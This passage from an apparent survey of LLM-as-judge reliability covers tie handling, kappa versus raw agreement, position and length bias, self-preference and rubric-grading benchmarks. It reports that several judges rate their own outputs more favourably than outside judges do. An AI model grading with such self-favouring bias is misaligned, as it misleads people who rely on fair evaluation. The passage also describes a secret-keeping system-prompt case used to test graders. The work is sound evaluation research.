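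Even without a margin, LLM graders give many outputs identical scores. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 graded 7,000 pairs of outputs both by scoring each output from 0 to 100 and by comparing the two directly, with a tie allowed. It used only about 20 different scores.

| Method | Ties | Agreement with the reference, ties excluded | Agreement, ties as half |
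|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 75.2% | 60.5% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 81.1% | 80.6% |

The methods look similar if we exclude ties, but direct comparison is 20 points ahead if we give each tie half credit, which is the average result of breaking ties at random.

Counting every tied score as correct inflates agreement. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), this lenient rule gave two graders 92.6% and 85.9% agreement with GPT-4's preferences, far more than when the preferred output had to score strictly higher. Under the lenient rule, a grader that gave every output 7 out of 10 would reach 100% agreement. *Ties Matter* (2023), a study of automatic translation metrics, proposed a better rule that credits a tie only if the human scores are also tied.

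The evidence is mixed on whether forcing a choice between outputs with equal or nearly equal scores reveals a real difference or just produces noise. In Landesberg's study, GPT-5 gave tied scores to 3,662 pairs in which the reference labels favoured one output. When asked to compare these outputs directly, GPT-5 nearly always picked a winner, and it was right 78.5% of the time. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two smaller models gave the outputs they compared similar scores, with average gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 on a 10-point scale. They also picked winners when forced to choose, but on many questions the winner changed from run to run.

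Differences between the samples probably explain much of the contrast. Landesberg's figure covers only pairs with a difference to find, and accuracy rose from 66.3% on the smallest differences to 94.1% on the largest. So *TrustJudge* (2025) seems too strict in defining a grader as inconsistent whenever it scores two outputs equally and then prefers one.

### From rubric scores to pass or fail

Comparing a rubric score with a test result for a single output requires a threshold that turns the score into a pass or a fail. On the median function, a threshold of 0.5 passes B and fails A, the reverse of the test results. A threshold of 0.3 passes both outputs, and a threshold of 0.7, which Raghavendra and colleagues use for code, fails both. No threshold can reproduce the test results here, because B fails the tests but scores higher than A on the rubric.

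Researchers who try many thresholds and report the best kappa will overstate agreement, so they should choose the threshold on separate data. *AgentLens* (2026), which scores how coding agents go about their work, chose its threshold of 46.4 by maximising Youden's J on a pilot set, then used it for all 1,815 attempts in the main set. However, the score includes whether the attempt passed its tests, so some agreement between the score and the tests is built in. *AgentLens* acknowledges this and uses a different score to check how well passes and failures separate.

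ROC-AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't need a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen passing output has a higher score than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counted as half. If three passing outputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 and two failing ones score 0.6 and 0.3, the passing output scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. A value of 0.5 is chance level. The AUC doesn't change if a grader lowers all its scores by 0.2, so it measures how well a rubric orders outputs but not how strict the grader is.

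Raghavendra and colleagues report an ROC-AUC of 0.886 and a PR-AUC of 0.722 for rubric scores against test results on code fixes by the model Qwen3-32B. PR-AUC summarises, across all thresholds, what share of the accepted fixes pass the tests and what share of the passing fixes the rubric accepts. Random scores would give a PR-AUC of about 0.23, the share of all fixes that passed, so 0.722 is a strong result.

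However, an AUC that pools many problems also compares fixes for different problems, so a rubric can do well just by giving low scores on hard problems, where most fixes fail. Landesberg found a similar effect across 5,000 prompts, where GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, but only 0.27 once the average for each prompt was removed. Choosing the highest-scoring of four outputs gave only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have given over a random choice.

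The code rubrics do much better on the same calculation. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 fixes solved 40.6% of problems, compared with 22.6% for a random choice and 51.4% for perfect selection. The rubrics therefore achieved about 62% of the possible improvement over a random choice.

### Which pairs are in the sample

Some benchmarks, such as JudgeBench, use only pairs with one right and one wrong output. In the central example, this would leave the 50 decided pairs, with no ties, and a kappa of 0.76. It also makes the judge's task easier, because one output is always correct. A judge that can't tell whether a function works may still be able to tell which of two functions is more likely to work. A judge that scores well on these pairs therefore might not be able to grade a single output or notice when both outputs are wrong.

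Pairs in which exactly one output passes also become rarer as models improve. If two outputs for a prompt each pass independently with probability p, exactly one passes with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 50% when p is 0.5 but only 18% when p is 0.9. For a strong model, the sample therefore consists mostly of the unusual prompts on which the model sometimes fails.

Agreement also depends on how difficult the pairs are. When Landesberg added deliberately bad outputs to a set of similar ones, agreement on the direction of the preference rose from 67.6% to 88.2%. The increase came from the new, easy pairs, on which the grader was right 98.2% of the time, while it did no better than before on the rest.

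### Agreement on outputs and agreement on rankings

Pass rates, average rubric scores and win rates can each be used to rank models, and a rank correlation can compare those rankings without converting one measure into another. The correlation between model rankings is usually much higher than the agreement on single outputs.

In *ProactBench*, Harfi, Salimi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on needs that a user implies but doesn't state. An LLM grader marks each output as a pass, a partial pass or a fail against a rubric written before the model answers. To see how much the grader mattered, they had three LLMs grade the same outputs from seven models. On 1,109 shared items, kappa between graders was only 0.35 to 0.46, but the Spearman correlation between their rankings of the models was 0.64 to 0.89.

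| Model graded | Rank by GPT-5.4 | Rank by Claude Opus 4.7 | Rank by Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7 | 6 | 6 |

The results give only weak support for Harfi and colleagues' description of the overall rankings as highly stable. The correlation is 0.64, but with seven models its 95% interval runs from −0.14 to 0.96, and the top model depends on the grader. Each grader also ranked its own developer's model higher than the other two graders did, although many scores are too close for any single swap in rank to mean much.

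In *ComplexIF* (2026), a test of how well models follow instructions, three LLM graders had kappas of 0.53 to 0.64 on single items but rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.98 over 14 models. Averaging over many items explains the difference, because it largely cancels random errors, though not errors that favour particular models. A grader that is equally strict with every model also lowers all the scores without changing their order.

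A ranking of a few models can't show which kind of error is present. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), a preregistered study, five LLM judges had a median kappa of 0.217 with human votes. When the judges ranked nine systems, the best two put 2 of the 36 pairs in a different order from the humans, and the worst put 15. All of these results were within the range that purely random errors would produce.

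Where the errors fall matters too. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, use the Bradley-Terry model, in which each item has a strength θ and the probability that i beats j is

**P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))**

If two items' strengths differ by 0.1, the stronger one wins 52% of the time, so a wrong verdict is weak evidence that the judge made a real error. If they differ by 3, it wins 95% of the time, and a wrong verdict is strong evidence. Brocai and Becker simulated judges that all agreed with humans on exactly 60% of pairs. The judges that made more of their errors on pairs with large differences in strength produced clearly worse rankings.

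The same pattern appeared with six real models on two collections of school texts and student essays. Judges that were more consistent when the order of far-apart pairs was swapped also tended to rank the texts more accurately, with a correlation of 0.90. For close pairs the correlation was 0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance with only 12 data points. The texts were written by people, so the result may not carry over fully to model outputs.

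Whether to compare the methods by how they rank models or by their verdicts on individual prompts depends on the use. A leaderboard can put models in the right order even if many individual verdicts are wrong. But a system that picks the best of several answers for a user needs the right verdict on each prompt, and a high rank correlation across models is not evidence that those verdicts will be right.

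### How to design a fair comparison

All the methods should grade the same outputs, as the three graders did in *ProactBench*. Otherwise, graders could differ because they graded different outputs. Researchers should draw pairs of outputs before anyone sees a grade, keep the pairs in which both outputs pass or both fail, and report these groups separately.

Grading should also be blind, meaning that no grader knows which model wrote an output, whether it passed its tests or what another grader decided. Harfi and colleagues followed this rule when they had people check 60 of GPT-5.4's verdicts. On the 45 outputs with at least three ratings, the majority verdict had a weighted kappa of 0.59 with GPT-5.4 (interval 0.34 to 0.79). They excluded any rater whose weighted kappa with GPT-5.4 was below 0.10, which is questionable because it selects for the agreement they wanted to measure. However,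 they set this cutoff in advance, and it removed only one person, raising kappa across individual ratings from 0.48 to 0.50.

Each LLM grader should grade every item several times, and a pairwise judge should be shown each pair in both orders. Repeated runs show how much of the disagreement between two methods comes from a grader giving the same item different results. Averaging repeated scores can also break ties. When Landesberg averaged five scores per output on 500 prompts, the share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%.

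Finally, researchers should fix the conversion rules before they see the results: the margin, the threshold, how to treat ties, and whether to use the majority or the average of repeated runs. They can still test other rules afterwards if they report them as checks. Itzhak and colleagues tried unweighted preferences, majority votes and stricter tie-breaking, and found mostly similar trends. Publishing the full table of counts, like the one for the 100 pairs above, lets readers apply a different rule.

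## How reliable are pairwise LLM judges?

The best pairwise judges of early 2026 almost always preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one. They agreed with human preferences less often, but about as often as human experts agreed with one another. Most of the evidence comes from Norman and colleagues, who collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges in March and April 2026. They ran three protocols. In the agreement protocol, each judge compared every pair once, and the researchers checked its verdicts against reference labels. In the consistency protocol, 17 of the judges compared each pair three to five times, in both orders. The bias audit tested whether verdicts depended on an output's position or length.

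### What the labels mean

MT-Bench, one of the study's three benchmarks, contributed 2,391 comparisons labeled with human preferences. Zheng and colleagues had 58 people, mostly graduate students, vote for the better of two answers or for a tie. When a vote differed from GPT-4's verdict, the team showed the voter that verdict. Voters called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

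Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built *JudgeBench* by having GPT-4o answer hard questions several times, checking the answers automatically, and keeping the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. This gave 350 pairs, each with one answer labelled correct and one labelled incorrect: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. Both answers come from the same model, so a judge can't get far by relying on style. The method also makes the benchmark unusually hard for GPT-4o itself.

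*RewardBench* (2024) contains pairs of answers, one "chosen" and one "rejected". Norman and colleagues used 2,981 of these pairs. The reason for the choice varies. In the safety section, the chosen answer often refuses a dangerous request, while in another section it handles a trick question properly. About a third of all the pairs compare correct code with buggy code.

### How the judges scored

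The table gives kappa for eight of the 21 judges, with each judge's rank in brackets.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 (3) | 0.545 (13) | 0.826 (12) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 (7) | 0.606 (9) | 0.879 (5) |
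| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 (18) | 0.289 (19) | 0.616 (21) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.376 (21) | 0.372 (16) | 0.798 (15) |
| **Range of all 21** | **0.38–0.51** | **0.27–0.88** | **0.62–0.90** |

Eleven judges moved by four or more places between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B fell furthest, from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the top three everywhere. (The paper's text also credits Claude Opus 4.6 with this, but its own table puts Opus fourth on RewardBench, by 0.001.)

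MT-Bench hardly separates the judges, which makes the shifts less surprising. The judges ranked 5th and 17th are only 0.035 apart. Norman and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but by the usual formula the margin of error for a typical judge is about 0.03, and the true margin is probably wider because the comparisons come from only 80 questions. On JudgeBench, Llama and MiniMax are 0.43 apart, with a margin of about 0.08 each. Someone who needs a judge to check correctness would therefore learn very little from its rank on MT-Bench.

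Part of the reason is that the human experts who supply the labels often disagree. In the original MT-Bench data, two experts gave the same verdict on 63% of first-turn comparisons and 67% of second-turn ones, counting ties. If chance agreement is a third, those figures correspond to kappas of about 0.44 and 0.50, close to the upper half of the judges' range. This disagreement leaves even a very good judge little room to score higher.

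Judges also disagree with one another. When Itzhak and colleagues had LLM judges compare solutions to short Python problems, Fleiss' kappa among the judges was 0.39. Kappa between LLM judges and humans was 0.78, but this was measured on easy cases. The human study used only 24 comparisons with the original prompts, and the team had selected short ones on which at least two LLM judges already agreed.

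### Does chance explain the gap on MT-Bench?

Norman and colleagues mainly claim that raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeds kappa by about 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge, because it includes agreement due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, matched 84.9% of the labels but had a kappa of 0.511.

If the labels are balanced, chance agreement can't explain the gap between 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.511. With two equally common labels, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.70. The paper describes MT-Bench as having three balanced labels (A, B and tie), which would lower chance agreement to a third and raise kappa to 0.77. For kappa to be 0.511, chance agreement would have to be 0.69. With two labels, one of them would have to cover about 81% of the pairs.

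A more likely explanation is that the two figures cover different sets of pairs. The match rate leaves out human ties, but the paper doesn't mention excluding them from kappa, and an appendix lists the MT-Bench format as "A/B/Tie". If kappa includes these ties, a judge that picks a winner on a pair that humans called a tie lowers kappa but not the match rate. Judges often do this. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called only 4.25% of single-turn comparisons ties.

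The average judge matched 83% of the labels and had a kappa of 0.44. These two figures are consistent if the 83% excludes ties, humans labelled a fifth of all pairs as ties, and the judge never did. Observed agreement over all pairs would then be 0.83 × 0.8 = 0.664 and chance agreement would be 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, giving a kappa of (0.664 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) = 0.44.

The original MT-Bench results show the same pattern. On first-turn answers, GPT-4 matched humans on 66% of comparisons with ties included and 85% with ties excluded, with corresponding kappas of roughly 0.49 and 0.70. The gap between the 85% match rate without ties and the 0.49 kappa with ties is 36 points, well within the range that Norman and colleagues report.

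This is still an inference, since the paper doesn't state how its kappa treats ties. RewardBench supports it, because its labels include no ties and Gemini 3.1 Pro's match rate of 95.6% there implies a kappa of 0.91, close to the reported 0.90. JudgeBench has no tied labels either but fits less well. A match rate of 96.4% implies a kappa of 0.93, but the paper reports 0.84, so something else must be affecting that figure.

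If the inference is right, chance accounts for 15 to 21 points of the gap on MT-Bench, depending on the judge. Most of the rest comes from how ties are treated. Reporting kappa is still good advice, but a kappa of 0.48 makes "85% agreement" on MT-Bench seem like weaker evidence of a judge's ability than it is.

### Position bias

A judge with no position bias that sees every pair in both orders should pick the output shown first half the time. Norman and colleagues define position bias as the distance between the share of first-shown outputs the judge picks and 0.5. They also report the flip rate, the share of pairs on which the verdict changes with the order.

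| Judge | Test-retest, MT-Bench | Position bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 0.189 | 0.367 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 0.122 | 0.219 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.020 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 0.047 | 0.127 | 0.380 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 0.038 | 0.022 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 0.057 | 0.077 | 0.253 |
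| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 0.181 | 0.156 |

Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability of any judge, measured by Krippendorff's alpha across repeated runs, but also the largest position bias. Repeated runs show the judge each pair in the same order, so test-retest reliability doesn't measure position bias.

High repeatability is also partly due to the temperature setting. Norman and colleagues ran every judge at temperature 0, where a model always chooses its most probable next word. They cite earlier tests in which judges repeated over 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0 but as few as 70% at temperature 1.

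Qwen's position bias of 0.192 is hard to reconcile with its flip rate. If a judge always picks a winner, only flipped pairs can move the first output's share of wins away from 0.5, and each one moves it by half a pair. Position bias therefore can't exceed half the flip rate, which would be 0.095 for Qwen on MT-Bench. The two measurements come from separate runs, and ties could distort either, but the paper doesn't discuss the discrepancy. The flip rate alone still shows that order affects Qwen's verdicts. Qwen gave nearly the same verdicts each time when the order stayed the same, but changed 19% of them on MT-Bench and 37% on JudgeBench when the order changed.

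A small position bias doesn't guarantee stable verdicts. MiniMax M2.7 had a bias of only 0.020 but a flip rate of 0.181. Its flips towards the first and second outputs mostly cancelled out, and some were probably random, since it had the lowest test-retest reliability. Norman and colleagues recommend checking that position bias is below 0.10 before trusting a judge with high test-retest reliability. GPT-4o-mini would pass that check on MT-Bench, even though output order decided 38% of its verdicts on JudgeBench. The flip rate on the intended task is therefore more useful.

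When the order of the two outputs was swapped, judges changed their verdict on an average of 10% of pairs on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. Order seems to matter most when a judge can't tell which output is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro usually could tell on JudgeBench, and they flipped on only 2% of pairs. This helps explain the very high flip rates in early studies. Zheng and colleagues tested position bias on pairs of similar answers, both from GPT-3.5, and even GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict on only 65% of them.

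Position bias also depends on the task and the prompt. *BayesJudge* (2026) had judges compare summaries from SummEval in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 comparisons. In 794 of them it chose whichever summary came second both times, and in one it chose whichever came first both times. On MT-Bench, the same model had a modest position bias of 0.041. On SummEval, GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second summary, by 273 to 27, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* the first answer won its majority verdict on 21 of 29 questions. A team that wants to correct for a model's position bias therefore has to measure it with its own prompt and outputs rather than rely on a published figure.

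### What order swapping can fix

Swapping the order of answers works best for averages. If a judge sees every pair in both orders, each model appears first equally often, so a general bias towards that position no longer favours either model. Randomising the order has nearly the same effect over many pairs and needs half as many judgements, but it leaves each single verdict as biased as before. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) chose randomisation after a check on rankings of five answers, where an answer's chance of being ranked first varied between 17.9% and 22.4% depending on its position.

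Swapping the order of the two outputs shows which individual verdicts depend on it, but not which verdict is right. Researchers need a rule for split results, where the verdict changes with the order. Zheng and colleagues count them as ties. Itzhak and colleagues keep the verdict in which the judge expressed more confidence, which avoids ties but relies on the judge's confidence being meaningful. Tan and colleagues count a split as an error, because every JudgeBench pair has a right answer, but if the judge picks the correct output in one order and calls a tie in the other, they count it as correct.

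Under this rule, a judge that guesses independently in each order is right both times on only 25% of pairs, and one that always picks the first output scores zero. Tan and colleagues instead use a random-guessing baseline of 50%, and conclude that GPT-4o with a basic prompt, at 50.9%, does no better than chance. That baseline fits only a judge that chooses the same output in both orders for reasons unrelated to correctness. GPT-4o was unreliable on these pairs, but it probably did better than guessing.

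Answer order can also invalidate a benchmark. The standard way of loading RewardBench for LLM judges puts the chosen answer first in every pair. A judge that always picked the first answer would then match every label, and kappa would be 0 for every judge because the labels never vary. Norman and colleagues had expected this to make their RewardBench results useless, but they randomised the order and obtained the kappas in the table above.

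### Length

Some early LLM judges often preferred answers padded with repetition. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a list and added a reworded copy of the list to each. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4.

Norman and colleagues found almost no sign that answer length affects newer judges' verdicts. On MT-Bench, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* found a slightly larger effect in its own evaluation, where the longer answer won 53.7% of 149,290 comparisons.

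These are weaker tests than the padding experiment because they don't hold quality constant. If the longer answers in a sample were worse, a judge biased toward length could still show a correlation near zero. The result from Norman and colleagues also comes from one benchmark and one prompt, and they warn against treating the problem as solved. Repeating the padding experiment with current judges would give stronger evidence.

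### Reasoning was mostly switched off

Many recent models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Norman and colleagues turned this off where they could, to keep the judges comparable and to stop long reasoning from cutting off the verdict. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept a small reasoning budget of 128 tokens (words or parts of words), and MiniMax M2.7 had no restriction. Some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead may come from this difference.

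The other reasoning models' scores probably understate their ability. Tan and colleagues ran o3-mini as a judge on JudgeBench at three levels of reasoning effort, and its accuracy was 70.6% at low effort, 76.6% at medium and 80.9% at high. On the 42 coding pairs, it rose from 83.3% to 100%. Judges were otherwise weak on coding. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88.1% of the coding problems itself but judged only 64.3% of the pairs correctly.

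Norman and colleagues also predicted that three models designed for reasoning would have position biases below 0.05. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ran with reasoning on, met the prediction, with a bias of 0.038. GPT-5.4 had a bias of 0.083 and DeepSeek V3.2 had 0.094, but both ran with reasoning switched off, so these results aren't good evidence that reasoning fails to reduce position bias.

### Self-preference

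A judge may also favour its own outputs. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than humans did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher rate, but they had too little data to tell whether this was a real bias. The newer study doesn't settle the matter, because the MT-Bench answers come from 2023 models and the JudgeBench answers from GPT-4o, so hardly any of the 21 judges rated their own answers on those benchmarks.

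Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model's outputs may really be better. Researchers therefore count how often a judge votes for its own output when that output is known to be worse. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) show in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that such votes aren't enough to establish self-preference. A judge tends to give wrong answers to questions it finds hard, and on those questions it may vote for a wrong answer no matter which model wrote it.

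Their remedy is to replace the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and keep the competing answer. They count as self-preference only the votes that the judge's own answer receives beyond those the substitute receives. They applied this method to four earlier experimental designs, with 16 models and nine datasets. On average, the judges' uncertainty explained 89.6% of the measured effect, and only about half of the results remained statistically significant. On one set of open-ended questions, Llama 3.1 8B had voted for its own worse answer 39.1% of the time, but only 6.8 percentage points of that were self-preference.

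The remaining effect may grow with model ability. On the same questions, it was zero or slightly negative for Qwen 2.5 models of up to 3 billion parameters, then 4.9 points at 7 billion, 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion. Results on newer judges are therefore important, but so far they conflict.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten judges that score items one at a time. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 rated their own selections higher than those of other models, while Grok 4.3 rated its own lower. The average self-preference was not significant after adjusting for quality, but the judges varied so much that some could still be biased.

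*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compared each judge's ranking of its own answer with outside judges' rankings of the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did. Showing the judges which model had written each answer made the effect slightly smaller, so hiding the names does little to prevent this bias.

These judges may simply repeat the errors in their own answers when they grade them. A model that makes a false medical claim in an answer will probably also accept that claim as a judge. An experiment by Tan and colleagues shows that judges can have trouble with their own outputs even when favouritism is impossible. They built a second set of pairs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote both answers. Sonnet's accuracy as a judge was 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs but 44.8% on its own, while GPT-4o's accuracy differed by less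 than 3 points between the two sets.

Using a different model as the judge avoids this problem, but the new judge may overlook similar mistakes. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites studies in which judges favoured models from their own family, or models that behaved like them. A judge from another developer is therefore safer than one from the same family as the model being graded, provided it doesn't make the same mistakes as that model when answering the same questions.

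## How reliable is rubric scoring by LLMs?

In some studies, LLM graders agree with people on individual criteria as well as people agree with one another. In others they do clearly worse, especially when the evidence is scattered through a long output. These results don't show whether the criteria capture quality. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai et al., 2025) had independent experts review rubrics for finance and law questions, and they accepted 93.9% of the criteria. But when two experts graded the same responses against such criteria, their kappa was only 0.59.

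### Agreement with human graders

Lawyers and finance professionals wrote the 1,100 questions and 19,356 criteria in PRBench. To choose a grader, Akyürek and colleagues took 101 of the questions, each with one response from GPT-5 and one from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two experts and three LLMs then marked whether each response met each criterion.

*BLUEX v2* (Santos, Bonás et al., 2026) ran a similar check on written answers to Brazilian university entrance exams. Two people graded five models' answers to 11 exam questions, giving 200 verdicts to compare with those of Sabiá-4, a Brazilian model. *SWE Atlas* also used 200 verdicts, on programming work by Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

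| Study | LLM grader | Human-LLM kappa | Human-human kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.589 |
| | o4-mini | 0.603 | |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | |
| Santos and colleagues | Sabiá-4 | 0.690 and 0.640 | 0.820 |
| *SWE Atlas* | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.88 | not reported |
| | GPT-5 | 0.84 | |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.78 | |

All these kappas pool verdicts across criteria, which can inflate them. Pooling also affects the human-human kappas, so comparing the two columns is safer than relying on the values in either one alone.

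On that comparison, the graders with the lowest kappas in the table are not the worst. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini matched an expert on PRBench about as well as a second expert did. Sabiá-4 had a higher kappa but fell short of the human level. It disagreed with one person on 21 of the 200 verdicts and with the other on 26, while the two people disagreed with each other on 11. By the usual formula, each of these kappas has a margin of error of 0.10 to 0.13, but the true margins are wider because the verdicts come from only 55 answers.

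Sabiá-4 mostly erred by marking criteria as met when the human graders did not. Santos and colleagues call such lenient errors preferable to strict ones in a benchmark that ranks models. But in the formula from Collot and colleagues, a 10% false positive rate shrinks the gap between two models by the same amount as a 10% false negative rate. Sabiá-4 also wrote the criteria from the official answers, so the study doesn't show how well it applies criteria that someone else wrote.

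*SWE Atlas* reports the highest agreement with people, 0.88 for Opus 4.5, and chose that model as its grader because of this result. Without a figure for agreement between people, we can't tell how close 0.88 is to the ceiling. Opus 4.5's lead over GPT-5 could also be luck, since the margin of error is roughly 0.07 if chance agreement was about 0.5. In addition, Opus 4.5 graded some of its own responses.

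The developers also had Opus 4.5 grade 30 answers to questions about codebases five times each. It gave the same verdict all five times on 99.2% of 510 criteria, and the average kappa between runs was 0.983. Kappa between different LLM graders was only 0.74 to 0.84 on 1,306 verdicts, so most of their disagreement must come from stable differences in how they interpret the criteria or the outputs rather than from random variation.

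The effect of a wrong verdict on one criterion depends on how the rubric combines the verdicts. In *SWE Atlas*, an answer to a codebase question passes only if it meets every criterion, and each question has 10.5 criteria on average. Suppose a grader is right on 95% of criteria and its errors are independent. An answer that meets all ten criteria of a rubric would then pass only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). If the rubric averaged the verdicts instead, the same answer would score 0.95 on average.

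### Grading long reports and coding sessions

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* introduces RuVerBench, the most detailed test of criterion-level accuracy. Each of its 2,458 items consists of a model's output, one criterion and a human label. Of these, 1,615 concern research reports, which average 7,100 tokens. The other 843 concern full records of coding agents at work, which average 49,400 tokens and include tool calls and failed attempts.

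Two groups of people independently labelled every item. They agreed on 90.4% of items, with a pooled kappa of 0.808, and the researchers rechecked each disagreement to settle the final label. The benchmark scores 18 LLM graders by balanced accuracy, averaged across four categories of criteria.

| Grader | Research reports | Coding sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
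| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 91.3 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| *Human groups, average* | *94.5* | *90.5* |

The best LLM graders score nearly as well as the human graders, even though the comparison favours the humans. When the two groups of humans agreed, their verdict became the reference label, so both groups were right by definition, whereas an LLM could still be marked wrong.

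If a grader is equally accurate on met and unmet criteria, its score can be converted to a kappa and compared with those above. Gemini's 94.7 on reports corresponds to a kappa of about 0.89, and GPT-5.4's 89.4 on coding sessions to about 0.68. The second kappa is lower partly because 83% of the coding criteria were met, which raises chance agreement. The coding scores are also imprecise, because only 145 criteria were unmet and these determine half of each score. The margin of error for a good grader is therefore at least 3 points, which is about the size of GPT-5.4's lead over Gemini on coding.

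The researchers read through the mistakes of leading models and found two main types. In the first, a grader accepts partial evidence as full compliance. In one example, condensed from a real case, a coding assistant has a hidden instruction never to reveal secret keys or mention that rule. A user asks for a key, and the assistant refuses, explaining that the workspace has a strict rule against exposing secrets. The LLM grader had to judge whether the assistant avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. It answered yes because the assistant had protected the key, but the correct answer is no because the assistant had revealed the rule.

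In the second type, a grader adds requirements that the criterion doesn't contain, such as a particular wording. GPT-5.4 often did this on coding sessions by treating optional steps as compulsory, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were more likely to overlook missing steps. On research reports, however, GPT-5.4 was lenient and Opus was strict. Because a grader's strictness varies with the kind of output, a team has to check it on the kind it will grade.

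The three models also made mostly different mistakes. On average, their sets of errors overlapped by 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on coding sessions. A badly worded criterion or a wrong label would probably have led all three to make the same mistake, so most of the errors seem to come from the individual graders.

A model with a good overall score can still be weak in one category. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 86.0 on coding criteria about the requested result but 72.1 on criteria about tool use. Tool-use criteria often require a grader to check every relevant tool call in the session, and missing one can make the verdict wrong.

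### Partial credit

Some rubrics allow a middle verdict for criteria that an output partly meets. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, tested whether a middle verdict affects agreement. Nine experts and three LLMs graded 303 research reports, marking each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Agreement was between 0.53 and 0.57. It rose to between 0.72 and 0.76 when the team counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied".

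These figures are macro F1 scores, not kappas. The F1 for each verdict is twice the number of items where the human and the grader both gave that verdict, divided by the number of times the human gave it plus the number of times the grader did. Macro F1 is the average of these scores over the possible verdicts, so a rarely matched middle category lowers it even if that category covers few items.

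Part of the gain is therefore arithmetic. Suppose a human and a grader produce these verdicts on 100 criteria:

| | Grader: satisfied | Grader: partial | Grader: not satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: satisfied | 40 | 8 | 2 |
| Human: partial | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Human: not satisfied | 3 | 7 | 20 |

The F1 scores are 0.80 for "satisfied", 0.29 for "partial" and 0.68 for "not satisfied", for a macro F1 of 0.59. Merging "partial" with "not satisfied" turns 14 disagreements into matches, which raises macro F1 to 0.80 and kappa from 0.45 to 0.60 even though neither grader changed any verdicts.

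Sharma and colleagues merged verdicts in the same way, so their result shows that people and LLMs agreed poorly on what counts as partial, but not how they would have graded if asked for a plain yes or no. In this study, dropping the middle verdict left the three research systems in the same order and slightly widened the gap between the best and the worst, from 11.1 to 12.8 points.

### Scales from 0 to 5, 10 or 100

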